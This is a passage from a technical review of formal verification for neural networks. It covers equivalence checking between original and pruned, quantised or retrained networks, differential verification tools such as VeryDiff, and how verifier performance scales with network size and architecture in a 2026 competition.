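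Teuber and colleagues developed another method, path enumeration, in a tool named NNEquiv. It follows whole sets of inputs through the networks:

1. Send the input set through f. Whenever a ReLU could be active or inactive, cut the set in two.
2. Take each resulting piece, on which f is linear, and go back to the inputs it came from.
3. Send those inputs through g and cut again where necessary.
4. Both networks are now linear on each piece, and so is their difference. A linear program finds its largest value.

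In the small example, f is x1 + x2 in the triangle where x2 ≥ |x1|. Network g cuts this triangle at x1 = 0. The difference f − g is (x1 + x2) − 2·x1 = x2 − x1 on the right-hand piece and x1 + x2 on the left-hand piece. Both reach their maximum of 1 at (0, 1). The whole square has six pieces, out of eight possible patterns.

The number of pieces can grow exponentially, and the basic version took 54,390 seconds on nine pairs of networks. Teuber and colleagues then replaced some of the cuts with a relaxation and cut further only if the relaxation couldn't prove equivalence. This reduced the total to 2,489 seconds. Further changes, including a rule that predicts how many cuts the next piece will need, reduced it to 1,553 seconds. The running time depends heavily on that prediction. A version with a more cautious rule, based on the largest number of cuts needed so far, took 19,191 seconds, while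 a simulated version that was always given the right number took 635.

The table compares the improved NNEquiv with MILPEquiv under a three-hour limit per query. All the pairs are equivalent on the chosen inputs, so every answer is UNSAT.

| Networks | Property | NNEquiv, seconds | MILPEquiv, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 1, retrained | ε = 0.05 | 167 | timeout |
| ACAS Xu 1, distilled | ε = 0.05 | 85 | timeout |
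| ACAS Xu 2, retrained | ε = 0.05 | 327 | timeout |
| ACAS Xu 2, distilled | ε = 0.05 | 109 | 320 |
| Digits, large | ε = 15 | 36 | 20 |
| Digits, small | top-1 | 14 | 4 |
| Digits, medium | top-1 | 95 | 4 |
| Digits, large | top-1 | 13 | 26 |
| Digits, larger | top-1 | 707 | 386 |

NNEquiv did better than MILPEquiv on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, but worse on four of the five pairs of digit classifiers, which have 64 inputs. The researchers suspect that the larger number of inputs slows down NNEquiv's linear programs. The proofs cover only input regions that the researchers chose to be hard for the basic version of NNEquiv, so they don't show that the networks are equivalent everywhere.

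A smaller ε made the proofs slower for both tools, much as proofs about one network take longer near the boundary.

Teuber and colleagues also tested how well the tools find counterexamples, using 900 queries with a limit of two minutes each. NNEquiv solved 890 in an average of 2.7 seconds, while MILPEquiv solved 305 in an average of 14.9 seconds, or 315 queries when it skipped calculating ReLU bounds. The researchers made the queries by sampling random inputs to find ones on which the networks disagreed, then drawing a box around each. The centre of every box is therefore a counterexample, so running both networks there would have solved all 900 queries. The results show how quickly the two methods find a counterexample on their own, but in practice a solver would try an attack first.

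### How VNN-LIB 2.0 names several networks

Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB format allowed only one network per query, so anyone with a question about two networks had to merge them into a single file first. Roy and colleagues give two objections to this. The solver can't share bounds between copies of a network, and the merged file isn't the one that will run in practice. Version 2.0, which Matthew Daggitt announced on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025, removes the restriction. The query for the two small networks could look like this, apart from a line with the version number:

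```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network g
  (declare-input  U float32 [2])
  (declare-output V float32 [1]))

(assert (and (<= -1.0 X[0]) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X[1]) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (== X[0] U[0]) (== X[1] U[1])))
(assert (or (> (- Y[0] V[0]) 0.5)
            (> (- V[0] Y[0]) 0.5)))
```

Each network has its own input variables here, and the third assertion makes the two sets equal. Without it, the solver could choose a different input for each network, and even an exact copy would appear to give different outputs. With separate inputs, the query for two ACAS Xu networks has 1,220 variables and 615 equations, five more of each than with shared inputs.

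A declaration can also state how two networks are related. The keyword "equal-to" means both names refer to the same file, which is useful for comparing a network's outputs on two different inputs. "Isomorphic-to" means the networks have the same graph of operations but different weights. Roy and colleagues give the example of checking equivalence after a network is retrained or quantised. A solver can use this information to apply results about one network to the other, which Roy and colleagues expect to save a lot of work. The smaller network g could not be declared isomorphic to f, because g has one ReLU and f has two.

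Isomorphic networks may use different number types, as a network and its quantised version often do, but the standard doesn't allow values of different types to be compared directly. If one network outputs a 32-bit number and the other a 16-bit number, someone may first have to add a conversion to one of them.

### The isomorphic ACAS Xu benchmark

The isomorphic ACAS Xu benchmark at VNN-COMP 2026 had 50 queries. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN decided all of them, 46 as UNSAT and 4 as SAT. PyRAT decided 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32.

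The competition report doesn't describe the 46 queries, so they may not be proofs of equivalence. The name probably comes from the VNN-LIB keyword. If so, each query involves two networks with the same structure, which need not behave alike. Any two of the 45 original ACAS Xu networks could count as isomorphic because they all have the same layers, but they are supposed to give different scores, since each handles a different combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

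The 46 UNSAT answers could plausibly be equivalence proofs if the second network were a slightly altered or retrained copy, if ε were large, or if the input regions were small. But the queries could just as plausibly be about something else, such as whether two networks ever give contradictory advice. We shouldn't count these answers as equivalence proofs, or compare them with the ACAS Xu runs on which MILPEquiv timed out, without knowing what the queries assert.

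## How do solvers use the similarity of two networks?

Differential verification extends the previous section's calculation for one changed weight to whole networks. It pairs each neuron of f with the neuron in the same position in g and bounds the difference between the two, layer by layer. The differences start at zero because both networks receive the same input.

### Passing differences through a layer

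Let f be the two-ReLU network, and let g be the same network with one weight changed from 1 to 1.1. The inputs lie between −1 and 1, as before.

```
f:   h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)        h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)     y = h1 + h2
g:   k1 = ReLU(1.1·x1 + x2)    k2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)     v = k1 + k2
```

The linear part of a layer comes first. Suppose a weight is w in f and w′ in g, and the values it multiplies are a in f and b in g. Then

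```
w·a − w′·b  =  w·(a − b)  +  (w − w′)·b
```

The first term passes on the existing difference between the inputs, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. The solver sums both terms over all of a neuron's weights and adds any difference in the constants. For the first neuron, the inputs are equal, so only (1 − 1.1)·x1 = −0.1·x1 remains, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. For the second neuron, the difference is 0.

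Next comes the ReLU. Call its input z in f and z′ in g, and let d = z − z′. Each ReLU can be active, inactive or unstable, so there are nine cases:

| ReLU in f | ReLU in g | Difference after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 |
| active | active | d |
| active | inactive | z |
| inactive | active | −z′ |
| unstable | inactive | ReLU(z) |
| inactive | unstable | −ReLU(z′) |
| unstable | active | d + ReLU(−z) |
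| active | unstable | d − ReLU(−z′) |
| unstable | unstable | between 0 and d |

The first four cases are linear and exact. In the next two, the solver can reuse the relaxation it already has for the single unstable ReLU. The last three need a new relaxation. The final row holds because ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign.

In the example, the first pair of ReLUs is unstable in both networks, so the difference stays between −0.1 and 0.1. The output difference y − v has the same bounds, which proves ε-equivalence for ε = 0.1 without any case splits. These bounds are nearly exact, since the true difference ranges from −0.1 to about 0.09. Relaxing the two networks separately allows a difference of 2.05 at the origin.

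If the output weight on g's first ReLU also changes from 1 to 1.1, the formula gains the term −0.1·k1. Since k1 can reach 2.1, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.31, which is the actual difference at the input (1, 1). The solver therefore needs ordinary bounds on the neurons as well as bounds on the differences.

### ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff

*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) introduced the method and compared its tool with two verifiers for single networks, ReluVal and DeepPoly, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Using those verifiers required merging the two networks into one. The comparison could not include Reluplex, which does not support the purely linear hidden layers that the merged network needs.

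The same three researchers published a successor, NeuroDiff, later that year. It approximates the differences more finely and outperformed the first tool. For each difference, both tools compute a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the input. They can prove ε-equivalence but not top-1 equivalence.

VeryDiff, the tool that Teuber and colleagues present in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, uses zonotopes instead. It writes each neuron as a constant plus a weighted sum of symbols, each of which lies between −1 and 1. In the small network, e1 and e2 stand for the two inputs, and each unstable ReLU adds a symbol for its relaxation error:

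```
h1 = 0.5·(e1 + e2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e3
h2 = 0.5·(e1 − e2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e4
y  = e1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4
```

The largest value of this expression is 3, the same limit that the triangle relaxation gives.

For an exact copy of the network, the output is e1 + 1 + 0.5·e5 + 0.5·e6. Subtracting the two networks' outputs cancels e1 but none of the error symbols, so the resulting bounds still allow a difference of 2. VeryDiff avoids this by tracking a third zonotope for the difference, which stays at zero for an exact copy. With the weight of 1.1, the difference after the first ReLU is −0.05·e1 + 0.05·e7, which again lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

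If the bounds are too wide for a proof, VeryDiff halves the input box and tries again on each half. It chooses which input to cut by estimating how much each influences the outputs, both directly and through unstable ReLUs. To find counterexamples, it tests the centre of each box and the points where the zonotope predicts the worst violation. It never splits on a ReLU, and Teuber and colleagues do not claim it is complete.

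### Results for ε-equivalence

Teuber and colleagues compared original networks with pruned versions in two sets of queries. The first set has 306 queries about ACAS Xu networks with 5% to 30% of their neurons removed, using ε = 0.05. The second has 701 queries about a handwritten-digit classifier with 5% of its neurons removed, using ε = 1. Each tool had two minutes per query. The speedups are medians over the queries that both VeryDiff and the other tool solved.

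| Networks | Tool | Equivalence proofs | Counterexamples | VeryDiff's median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | |
| | α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 15 |
| | Marabou | 110 | 109 | 141 |
| | NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 37 |
| | MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | 7,225 |
| Digits | VeryDiff | 352 | 62 | |
| | α,β-CROWN | 175 | 110 | 517 |
| | Marabou | 10 | 24 | 184 |
| | NNEquiv | 0 | 103 | 13 |

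On the digit networks, VeryDiff found twice as many proofs as α,β-CROWN but only a little over half as many counterexamples. Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples because it uses adversarial attacks. Someone who wants both proofs and counterexamples could run an attack first and then VeryDiff.

The speedups over α,β-CROWN are less reliable than the number of proofs. All the tools ran on a single processor thread, although α,β-CROWN is built for graphics processors. On the digit networks, its settings also made it spend 80% of its time refining the bounds of hidden neurons. Teuber and colleagues warn that this may exaggerate the 517-fold speedup.

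NeuroDiff only checks whether one chosen output, usually the predicted class, changes by more than ε, so comparing VeryDiff with it required a different property. VeryDiff found more proofs than NeuroDiff, 169 to 121 on ACAS Xu and 457 to 410 on the digits. The gap in counterexamples was much larger, at 161 to 79 on ACAS Xu and 242 to 48 on the digits.

The preprint by Teuber and colleagues includes a test of VeryDiff without the third zonotope, which shows how much differential verification contributes. On the digit networks, the number of proofs fell from 352 to 23, so nearly all of them depended on tracking the differences between the two networks. On digit networks that had been retrained after pruning, the number fell from 484 to 106. On ACAS Xu, the simpler version still found 149 proofs, one fewer than the full version, and was usually slightly faster. VeryDiff's lead over α,β-CROWN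 on ACAS Xu must therefore come from other parts of the tool, such as its fast bounds and its way of cutting the input box.

### Why top-1 equivalence gains so little

When VeryDiff checked top-1 equivalence on the digit networks, tracking the differences slightly reduced the number of proofs, from 895 to 885 on one set of queries and from 1,433 to 1,401 on another. The extra calculation took time that the tool could have spent splitting the input box into smaller pieces.

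The small example shows why the difference bounds did not help. Suppose both networks label an input "high" if the output is at least 1.5. At the input (0.73, 0), f outputs 1.46 and g outputs about 1.53, so their labels differ although their outputs are only 0.07 apart. A bound on the difference cannot rule out such disagreements, because f's output can be arbitrarily close to the threshold.

Let the lead be the score of f's chosen class minus the score of some other class. Top-1 equivalence requires that whenever the lead is at least 0 in f, it is also at least 0 in g. If the difference bounds allow the lead to shrink by 0.1, they guarantee only that it is at least −0.1 in g, which is not enough to prove equivalence. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limitation applies to differential verification whatever shapes a tool uses for its bounds.

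The problem disappears if the claim leaves out inputs near the boundary. The outputs in the example differ by at most 0.1, so f and g agree on every input where f's output is below 1.4 or at least 1.6.

### Restricting the claim to confident predictions

A threshold such as 1.6 has no meaning outside this example, so Teuber and colleagues use the classifier's confidence instead. Many classifiers use the softmax function to turn their scores into confidences. The confidence for class k is exp(s_k) divided by the sum of exp(s_j) over all classes. The networks are δ-top-1 equivalent if g chooses the same class as f on every allowed input where f's confidence is at least δ.

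Softmax is not linear, but a confidence of at least δ implies a linear condition. The chosen class must then lead every other class by at least

```
ln(δ / (1 − δ))
```

For δ = 0.9 this is about 2.2, and for δ = 0.99 about 4.6. The proof now succeeds if the difference bounds show that no lead shrinks by more than this amount. For instance, ε-equivalence with ε = 1 implies 0.9-top-1 equivalence, because a lead can shrink by at most 2ε = 2, which is less than 2.2.

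The linear condition is exact for two classes, but with more classes it also admits some inputs with confidence below δ. For five classes and δ = 0.9, the confidence can be as low as 0.69. The proof is still sound, but the solver can raise false alarms, which are inputs where the networks disagree but f isn't confident enough for the claim to apply.

### Pruned particle-jet classifiers

The main test of this property uses networks that classify particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Such a network might one day help decide within a strict time limit which collisions to record, so it has to be very small. Teuber and colleagues trained four networks with 16 inputs, five classes and between 40 and 160 ReLUs. They pruned 10% to 50% of the ReLUs in each and trained the pruned networks a little further. Combining these networks with several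 input box sizes and confidence thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9999999 gave 1,600 queries.

VeryDiff found counterexamples for 1,427 of them. Many of the pruned networks had become less accurate. One fell from 75% accuracy to 37%, so no verifier could have proved it equivalent to the original at a useful threshold.

VeryDiff proved 77 of the other 173 queries within ten minutes each, while α,β-CROWN proved 18. The paper's headline claim of a speedup of more than 300 times comes from the queries that both proved, where the median was 324.5. There were at most 18 such queries, about small networks, and α,β-CROWN again ran without a graphics card. VeryDiff without the third zonotope proved 73 of the queries, so most of its lead over α,β-CROWN doesn't come from differential verification here either.

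Differential verification helps at the more useful thresholds. In one case, VeryDiff proved 0.9-top-1 equivalence in 300 seconds with difference bounds. Without them, it had covered only 19% of the input box after ten minutes, even though it split the box four times as often. The largest speedup from the bounds was 677 times, at δ = 0.99. The advantage shrinks as δ approaches 1, because the claim then covers so few inputs that it is easy to prove without them.

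A second test used classifiers that use seven measurements to distinguish two varieties of rice. For networks that the researchers had only pruned, VeryDiff found 236 proofs with the difference bounds and 200 without them. For networks that they had also retrained, it found 347 with the bounds and 339 without them.

### What the restricted guarantee leaves out

A proof for δ = 0.9 doesn't cover inputs where f is less than 90% confident. The networks may disagree on all of these inputs, which probably include many of the hard cases a user cares about. The guarantee also depends only on f's confidence, not g's. When f has low confidence, g may choose another class with high confidence, and when f has high confidence, g only has to choose the same class, by any margin.

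The usefulness of the guarantee also depends on f's confidence. If f is rarely confident, the property holds almost automatically, and if f is confident but wrong, g makes the same mistakes. Teuber and colleagues consider this acceptable because the developer already trusts f. They also point to research on calibration, which trains networks so that their confidence matches how often they are right.

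α,β-CROWN matched VeryDiff's guarantee on three of the ten particle-jet networks for which it proved anything, but both tools had only reached a threshold of δ = 0.9999999. The threshold should therefore always accompany the result.

### When the method loses its advantage

Differential verification needs a sensible way to pair neurons in one network with neurons in the other. VeryDiff's version requires both networks to have the same number of layers. If one layer is narrower than the matching layer in the other network, the tool can pad it with neurons that always output zero. A small network distilled from a deep one usually has no sensible pairing with the original.

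Reordered neurons can loosen the bound on the output difference even when the networks compute the same function. Suppose g is an exact copy of the small network with its two hidden neurons swapped. The solver now pairs x1 + x2 with x1 − x2, whose difference, 2·x2, ranges from −2 to 2. After the ReLUs and the sum, the differential zonotope still allows an output difference of 2, the same as relaxing the two networks separately. Matching neurons with equal weights first fixes this for an exact copy, but two separately trained networks may not have a good match.

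Large weight changes also make the method less effective. Teuber and colleagues measured this on the rice classifiers by summing the absolute differences between the two networks' weights. When the total was below 20, difference bounds sped up proofs by a median of more than 100 times. They worked best overall when the total was below 100. More pruning and longer retraining both increase the total.

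The gains were also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two, partly because more layers contain more changed weights. The relaxation errors probably also build up from layer to layer. Teuber and colleagues suggest that anyone who plans to verify equivalence should make a network wider rather than deeper.

### Quantised networks

A quantised network has the same structure as the original and nearly the same weights, which seems ideal for a solver that uses their similarity. However, the quantised network also rounds its intermediate values. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) describes a typical layer, which multiplies and adds whole numbers, scales the result down, rounds it, and clips it to the range that the available bits can represent.

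Differential verification can treat each rounding step as one more small difference between the two networks. Suppose a quantised version of the two-ReLU network rounds each hidden value to the nearest multiple of 1/8. Rounding changes each of the two values by at most 1/16, so the output changes by at most 1/8. Since y never exceeds 2, the quantised output never exceeds 2.125.

QEBVerif is designed for this task. Teuber and colleagues describe its analysis as sound and complete for quantised networks, but it doesn't directly apply to the pruned networks in their tests.

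Without an error bound, a proof about the original network doesn't apply to the quantised one. Henzinger and colleagues cite earlier work that found networks, some in practical use, that satisfy or violate a property depending on how many bits they use. The alternative is to verify the quantised network on its own, using its exact arithmetic. Rounding turns the two straight pieces of a ReLU into a staircase with a huge number of steps, which makes methods based on linear programming very inefficient. Henzinger and colleagues instead encode the network bit by bit for an SMT solver, and their improvements made this up to a thousand times faster.

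They also prove that exact verification of quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers believe it is much larger than NP. The proof uses numbers whose length in bits grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so the result has little bearing on ordinary 8-bit networks. For those networks, a counterexample is short and you can check it by running the network, so the problem is in NP.

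### Circuits extracted from a network

Researchers who study how networks work internally sometimes extract a circuit, a small part of a network that they believe is responsible for a particular behaviour. Checking whether the circuit matches the full network on some set of inputs is an equivalence query, where f is the full network and g is f with most of its neurons removed or held at fixed values.

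A circuit that keeps only the first ReLU of the two-ReLU network computes h1 instead of h1 + h2, so its error is h2, which can reach 2 on the full input square. But h2 is 0 whenever x1 ≤ x2, so the circuit matches the network exactly on half of the square. With x1 ≤ x2 as a constraint, a solver can immediately determine that the second ReLU is inactive, and the proof needs no splits.

This example is unusually easy. Removing a neuron changes the weights a lot, so differential verification is likely to help only if the removed neurons are inactive or nearly constant on the chosen inputs.

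### Proving that two computation graphs are equal

Developers sometimes change how a model is computed without changing its weights, for example by splitting it across many processors or moving it to faster software. A computation graph shows the operations, such as matrix products, and which results feed into which. If the change was correct, the old and new graphs compute the same function on real numbers, and a proof of this can use algebra instead of case splits.

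Suppose the original graph computes a1·b1 + a2·b2 and the new one computes each product on a different processor. The new graph is correct if it then adds the two results. If a bug leaves out the addition, setting all four values to 1 reveals the error, because the original gives 2 and each processor holds only 1.

Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, check plans for training large language models on many processors. Errors in such plans can go unnoticed for weeks because training appears to run normally. The training software keeps a record of which piece of each original matrix ended up on which processor, and the method uses it as follows:

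1. Cut both graphs into short matching stages at points where the record links them.
2. Shrink the matrices in each stage. Every entry of a matrix product follows the same formula, so a small matrix can stand in for a huge one. Lu and colleagues prove that the result carries over to full size.
3. Have an SMT solver check that equal inputs to a stage always give equal outputs.
4. Chain the stages together. If every stage matches, so do the whole graphs.

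The method verified training plans for Llama3 with 405 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, taking up to half a day for the largest. Size matters little because the proof treats the weights as symbols, so the solver doesn't use their values. The solver also doesn't have to split into cases for ReLUs and similar functions, because if a = b, then ReLU(a) = ReLU(b) whether or not the ReLU is active. The proof covers only the plan, in exact arithmetic, and assumes the software carries it out correctly.

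*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses rewriting instead. Its tool, Emerge, compares a model's implementations in two software libraries, Transformers and vLLM, without a record of how their parts correspond. It first matches the weights by value, and can recognise, for instance, that one library stores a matrix with its rows and columns swapped. It then runs both versions and looks for intermediate results that agree. For each matching pair, it searches for a rewrite rule that explains the agreement, and reuses that rule wherever it applies. Run times ranged from 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 model to 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters.

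A positive answer from Emerge is weaker than an UNSAT answer because the tool proves only simple rules with an SMT solver and tests others on random inputs. The rules it only tests include the one for vLLM's attention operation, a central part of language models. Emerge is perhaps more useful for finding bugs. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs and eight new problems that the libraries' developers confirmed. Two of the three bugs it missed were in code branches that the test inputs never reached.

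Rewriting can also handle the swapped neurons that defeat differential verification, because it can apply the rule h1 + h2 = h2 + h1. But it can't show that two networks are equivalent when a weight changes from 1 to 1.1, because they are different functions. The same applies to pruned, retrained and separately trained networks. Developers want to know whether the outputs of such networks stay close enough on a certain set of inputs, which requires numerical bounds.

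## Which sizes and architectures can be checked?

The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. In VNN-COMP 2026, PyRAT proved 15 of 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But it proved none of the 68 true properties in a benchmark about keeping a small drone stable. Ladner and colleagues list that network with 275 parameters. Some of the difference may be due to time limits, which were 20 minutes per query for VGG-16 and about 27 seconds for the drone.

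### What each count predicts

The number of parameters mainly affects how much memory and time one bound calculation takes. As CROWN works back from the output, it needs both the weights and the coefficient matrices it builds from them. For d layers of width h, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, estimate the peak at about

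```
(d + C) · h²
```

numbers, where C is how many coefficient matrices are in memory at once. One of their test networks had 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 ReLUs. Its first layer's weights took up about 4 GB, but bounding a batch of 2,048 inputs took almost 27 GB. The largest graphics card available in VNN-COMP has 24 GB.

Dividing the calculation between two cards halved the memory used on each. But in deeper networks this method falls back on interval bounds for some hidden neurons, and on a six-layer network the output bounds shifted by 750 or more. A second method, which divides only the stored weights, gave exactly the same bounds as a single card but reduced peak memory by 34% to 39%.

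Once the solver splits a query into cases, the weights matter less, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the bottleneck became storing the slopes that α-CROWN tunes for individual neurons. With the second method, they obtained an UNSAT answer for the larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks in the competition. α,β-CROWN already proves such properties on one graphics card, so this result doesn't extend the range of networks that tools can verify.

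Variables and equations grow more slowly than parameters. The weights are coefficients in the equations, so ACAS Xu's 13,000 parameters fit into 305 equations, an average of about 43 per equation. Doubling the width of every hidden layer would roughly double the variables and equations but nearly quadruple the parameters.

Convolutional layers weaken even this link, because many of their neurons share the same weights. The first layer of the standard VGG-16 has 1,792 parameters and 3.2 million ReLUs, while the first fully connected layer has 103 million parameters and 4,096 ReLUs. The whole network has about 13.6 million ReLUs. The formula for fully connected networks gives about 27 million variables, not counting the pooling layers.

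The number of cases a solver may have to consider depends on how many ReLUs are unstable, which none of these counts measures. With k unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2^k activation patterns. The same network can have many unstable ReLUs in one query and none in another.

Suppose the inputs of the two-ReLU network lie within ε of the point (0.6, 0.1). At that point its ReLUs receive 0.7 and 0.5, and each of these values can move by up to 2ε. A ReLU becomes unstable when its input can cross zero:

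| ε | First ReLU's input | Second ReLU's input | Unstable ReLUs | Possible patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 to 1.3 | −0.1 to 1.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 to 1.5 | −0.3 to 1.3 | 2 | 4 |

With ε = 0.2, the network is linear on the whole box, so a single bound calculation gives the exact answer.

The input to a first-layer ReLU can move by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the network inputs that are allowed to change. When more network inputs can change, more ReLUs therefore tend to be unstable. Splitting the input box into smaller boxes also becomes impractical.

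### ACAS Xu since 2017

Every ACAS Xu query about a single network has 610 variables, 305 equations and 300 ReLUs. An equivalence query about two of the networks has 600 ReLUs. The benchmark's 186 queries check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each.

Some of the original runs took days, but in 2026 α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck all solved all 186 queries within the 116-second limit per query. CORA missed two, and NeuralSAT and nnenum missed three each. The networks haven't changed, so the improvement must come from better algorithms and faster hardware.

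Solving times still vary a lot between queries with identical counts. nnenum took between 1 and 77.5 seconds per query on the first 28 queries in the published list, all of them UNSAT. The networks have the same shape but different weights, so the number of unstable ReLUs and the margin by which the property holds can differ.

### Results by architecture

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on 13 benchmarks from the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026. Where only a benchmark's total time is known, the limit is an average. A dash means there is no reliable figure. The ReLU count for VGG-16 comes from the standard design.

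| Network | Parameters | ReLUs | Inputs | Limit, seconds | UNSAT | SAT | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | – | 2 | 600 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 300 | 5 | 116 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| cGAN image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | – | 5 | 1,030 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Drone controller | 275 | – | 6 | 27 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safe NLP | 4,000 | 128 | 30 | 20 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
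| CORA, fully connected | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 1,750 | 784 or 3,072 | 30 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| MetaRoom, convolutional | 466,000 to 7.4 million | – | 5,376 | 210 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million | – | 3,072 | 100 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | – | 9,408 | 100 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 13.6 million | 150,528 | 1,200 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
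| Small Yolo object detector | – | – | 8,112 | 300 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | – | 3,072 | 100 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | none | 2,700 to 12,288 | 480 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The share of undecided queries tracks input dimension more closely than parameter count. In the first five rows, where networks have at most 30 inputs, α,β-CROWN left one of 1,399 queries undecided. In the other eight, it left 184 of 1,015 undecided, or 18%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of input dimension, because the proposers of several image benchmarks removed the easy queries. There are also exceptions, such as MalBeWare, where α,β-CROWN decided every query on networks with about 4,000 inputs and up to 1.5 million parameters.

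Parameter count can be a misleading guide to how hard a network is to check. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but many of these are zeros, which appear when the networks' separate computation paths are stacked into ordinary layers. The networks have only two inputs, and five tools solved all 32 queries.

The ResNets (networks with shortcut connections that skip layers) are much closer to practical image classifiers. The larger CIFAR-100 network has 19 convolutional layers and is almost a standard ResNet-18. α,β-CROWN decided 80% of the CIFAR-100 queries and 88.5% of the Tiny ImageNet queries, even though both benchmarks leave out every property that plain CROWN can prove.

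### How VGG-16 can be provable

The VGG-16 queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. Changing one interior pixel affects only nine positions in the first layer, because each filter covers a 3-by-3 patch. Across the layer's 64 filters, that is 576 ReLUs. The other 3.2 million ReLUs in the layer receive constant inputs. The affected area grows with every layer, but the solver starts with a much smaller problem than the network's size suggests.

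α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, including any in which every pixel may change. However, the benchmark's description does not give the size of the changes, and this matters as much as the number of changed pixels. A proof for a very small ε can be easy on a huge network and mean little in practice.

MetaRoom shows how small the allowed changes can be. Its networks recognise objects in a room, and the queries cover the images a camera might take after a slight movement, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Proofs on these sets of images are sound, but a robot's camera moves much further in ordinary use.

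### Binarised networks

The traffic-sign networks use weights and activations of −1 and +1, with a sign function in place of ReLU. The sign function is hard to relax because it jumps from −1 to +1 at zero. If a ReLU's input lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the triangle relaxation has a maximum gap of 0.005, and tighter bounds shrink it further. For a sign function with the same input range, a convex relaxation has to allow almost every value between −1 and +1 when the input is near zero, however tight the bounds are.

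α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of the 45 traffic-sign properties, so at most nine can be true. The lack of proofs is therefore weak evidence of how well the tools could prove true properties of binarised networks. The counterexamples show that these three classifiers are often fragile, even though the best is 96% accurate on ordinary German traffic signs.

### Adding unstable ReLUs without changing the function

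ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable ReLUs. Comparing the original with the rewritten version is a more direct test of how much unstable ReLUs matter than comparing different networks.

A small example shows how such a rewrite can work. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between 1 and 3. The ReLU is always active, so its output is z. The following expression gives the same output:

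```
z = ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2
```

Both new ReLUs have inputs between −1 and 1, so both are unstable. At z = 2, the triangle relaxation lets each output anything from 0 to 0.5. The expression can then take any value from 1.5 to 2.5, although its true value is 2. The solver has to split to remove an error that didn't exist in the original network.

The competition's version took its original queries from ACAS Xu and three sets of image classifiers, and gave each rewritten query three times the usual time limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 queries. PyRAT, Bright and n2v also found all 24 counterexamples, but proved only 70, 58 and 9 of the 96 true properties, respectively. The extra unstable ReLUs may have caused these failures, but the published counts don't separate the original networks from the rewritten ones.

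### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also train a network so that fewer ReLUs are unstable. Ordinary training measures the error on each training image. Interval bound propagation (IBP) training instead computes interval bounds for the whole box around the image and measures the error for the worst outputs those bounds allow. Reducing this error requires narrow intervals, which can come from smaller weights or from ReLU inputs that stay away from zero.

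Smaller weights also make it harder for the network to respond differently to two similar images, even when they belong to different classes. Many methods therefore train on a mix of the IBP error and an ordinary or adversarial error. One of the vision transformers in the table was trained with the IBP error weighted at only 0.01.

Certified training can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. In the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, the standard CIFAR-10 network trained for ε = 2/255 classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, while the one trained for 8/255 classifies 57.2% correctly. Ordinary training commonly gives more than 90% on CIFAR-10, although there are no ordinarily trained versions of these networks for an exact comparison.

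In return, verification became easier. For the standard network, the share of queries that timed out fell from 6.6% at ε = 2/255 to 1.3% at ε = 8/255, even though the input boxes were four times as wide in each direction. Making the network wider more than doubled the share of timeouts at 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255, probably because the stronger training at 8/255 left few unstable ReLUs in either network. The network trained for 8/255 also misclassifies more images, which need no proof attempt, so better training explains only part of the drop.

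The CORA benchmark was designed to compare three training methods on one architecture with seven hidden layers of 250 ReLUs: ordinary training, IBP training and set-based training, which passes sets of inputs through the network instead of single images. The competition reports only combined results for the three methods. Of the 152 queries that α,β-CROWN decided, 127 were SAT, so most of the properties are false and no verifier could have proved them.

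### What attention adds

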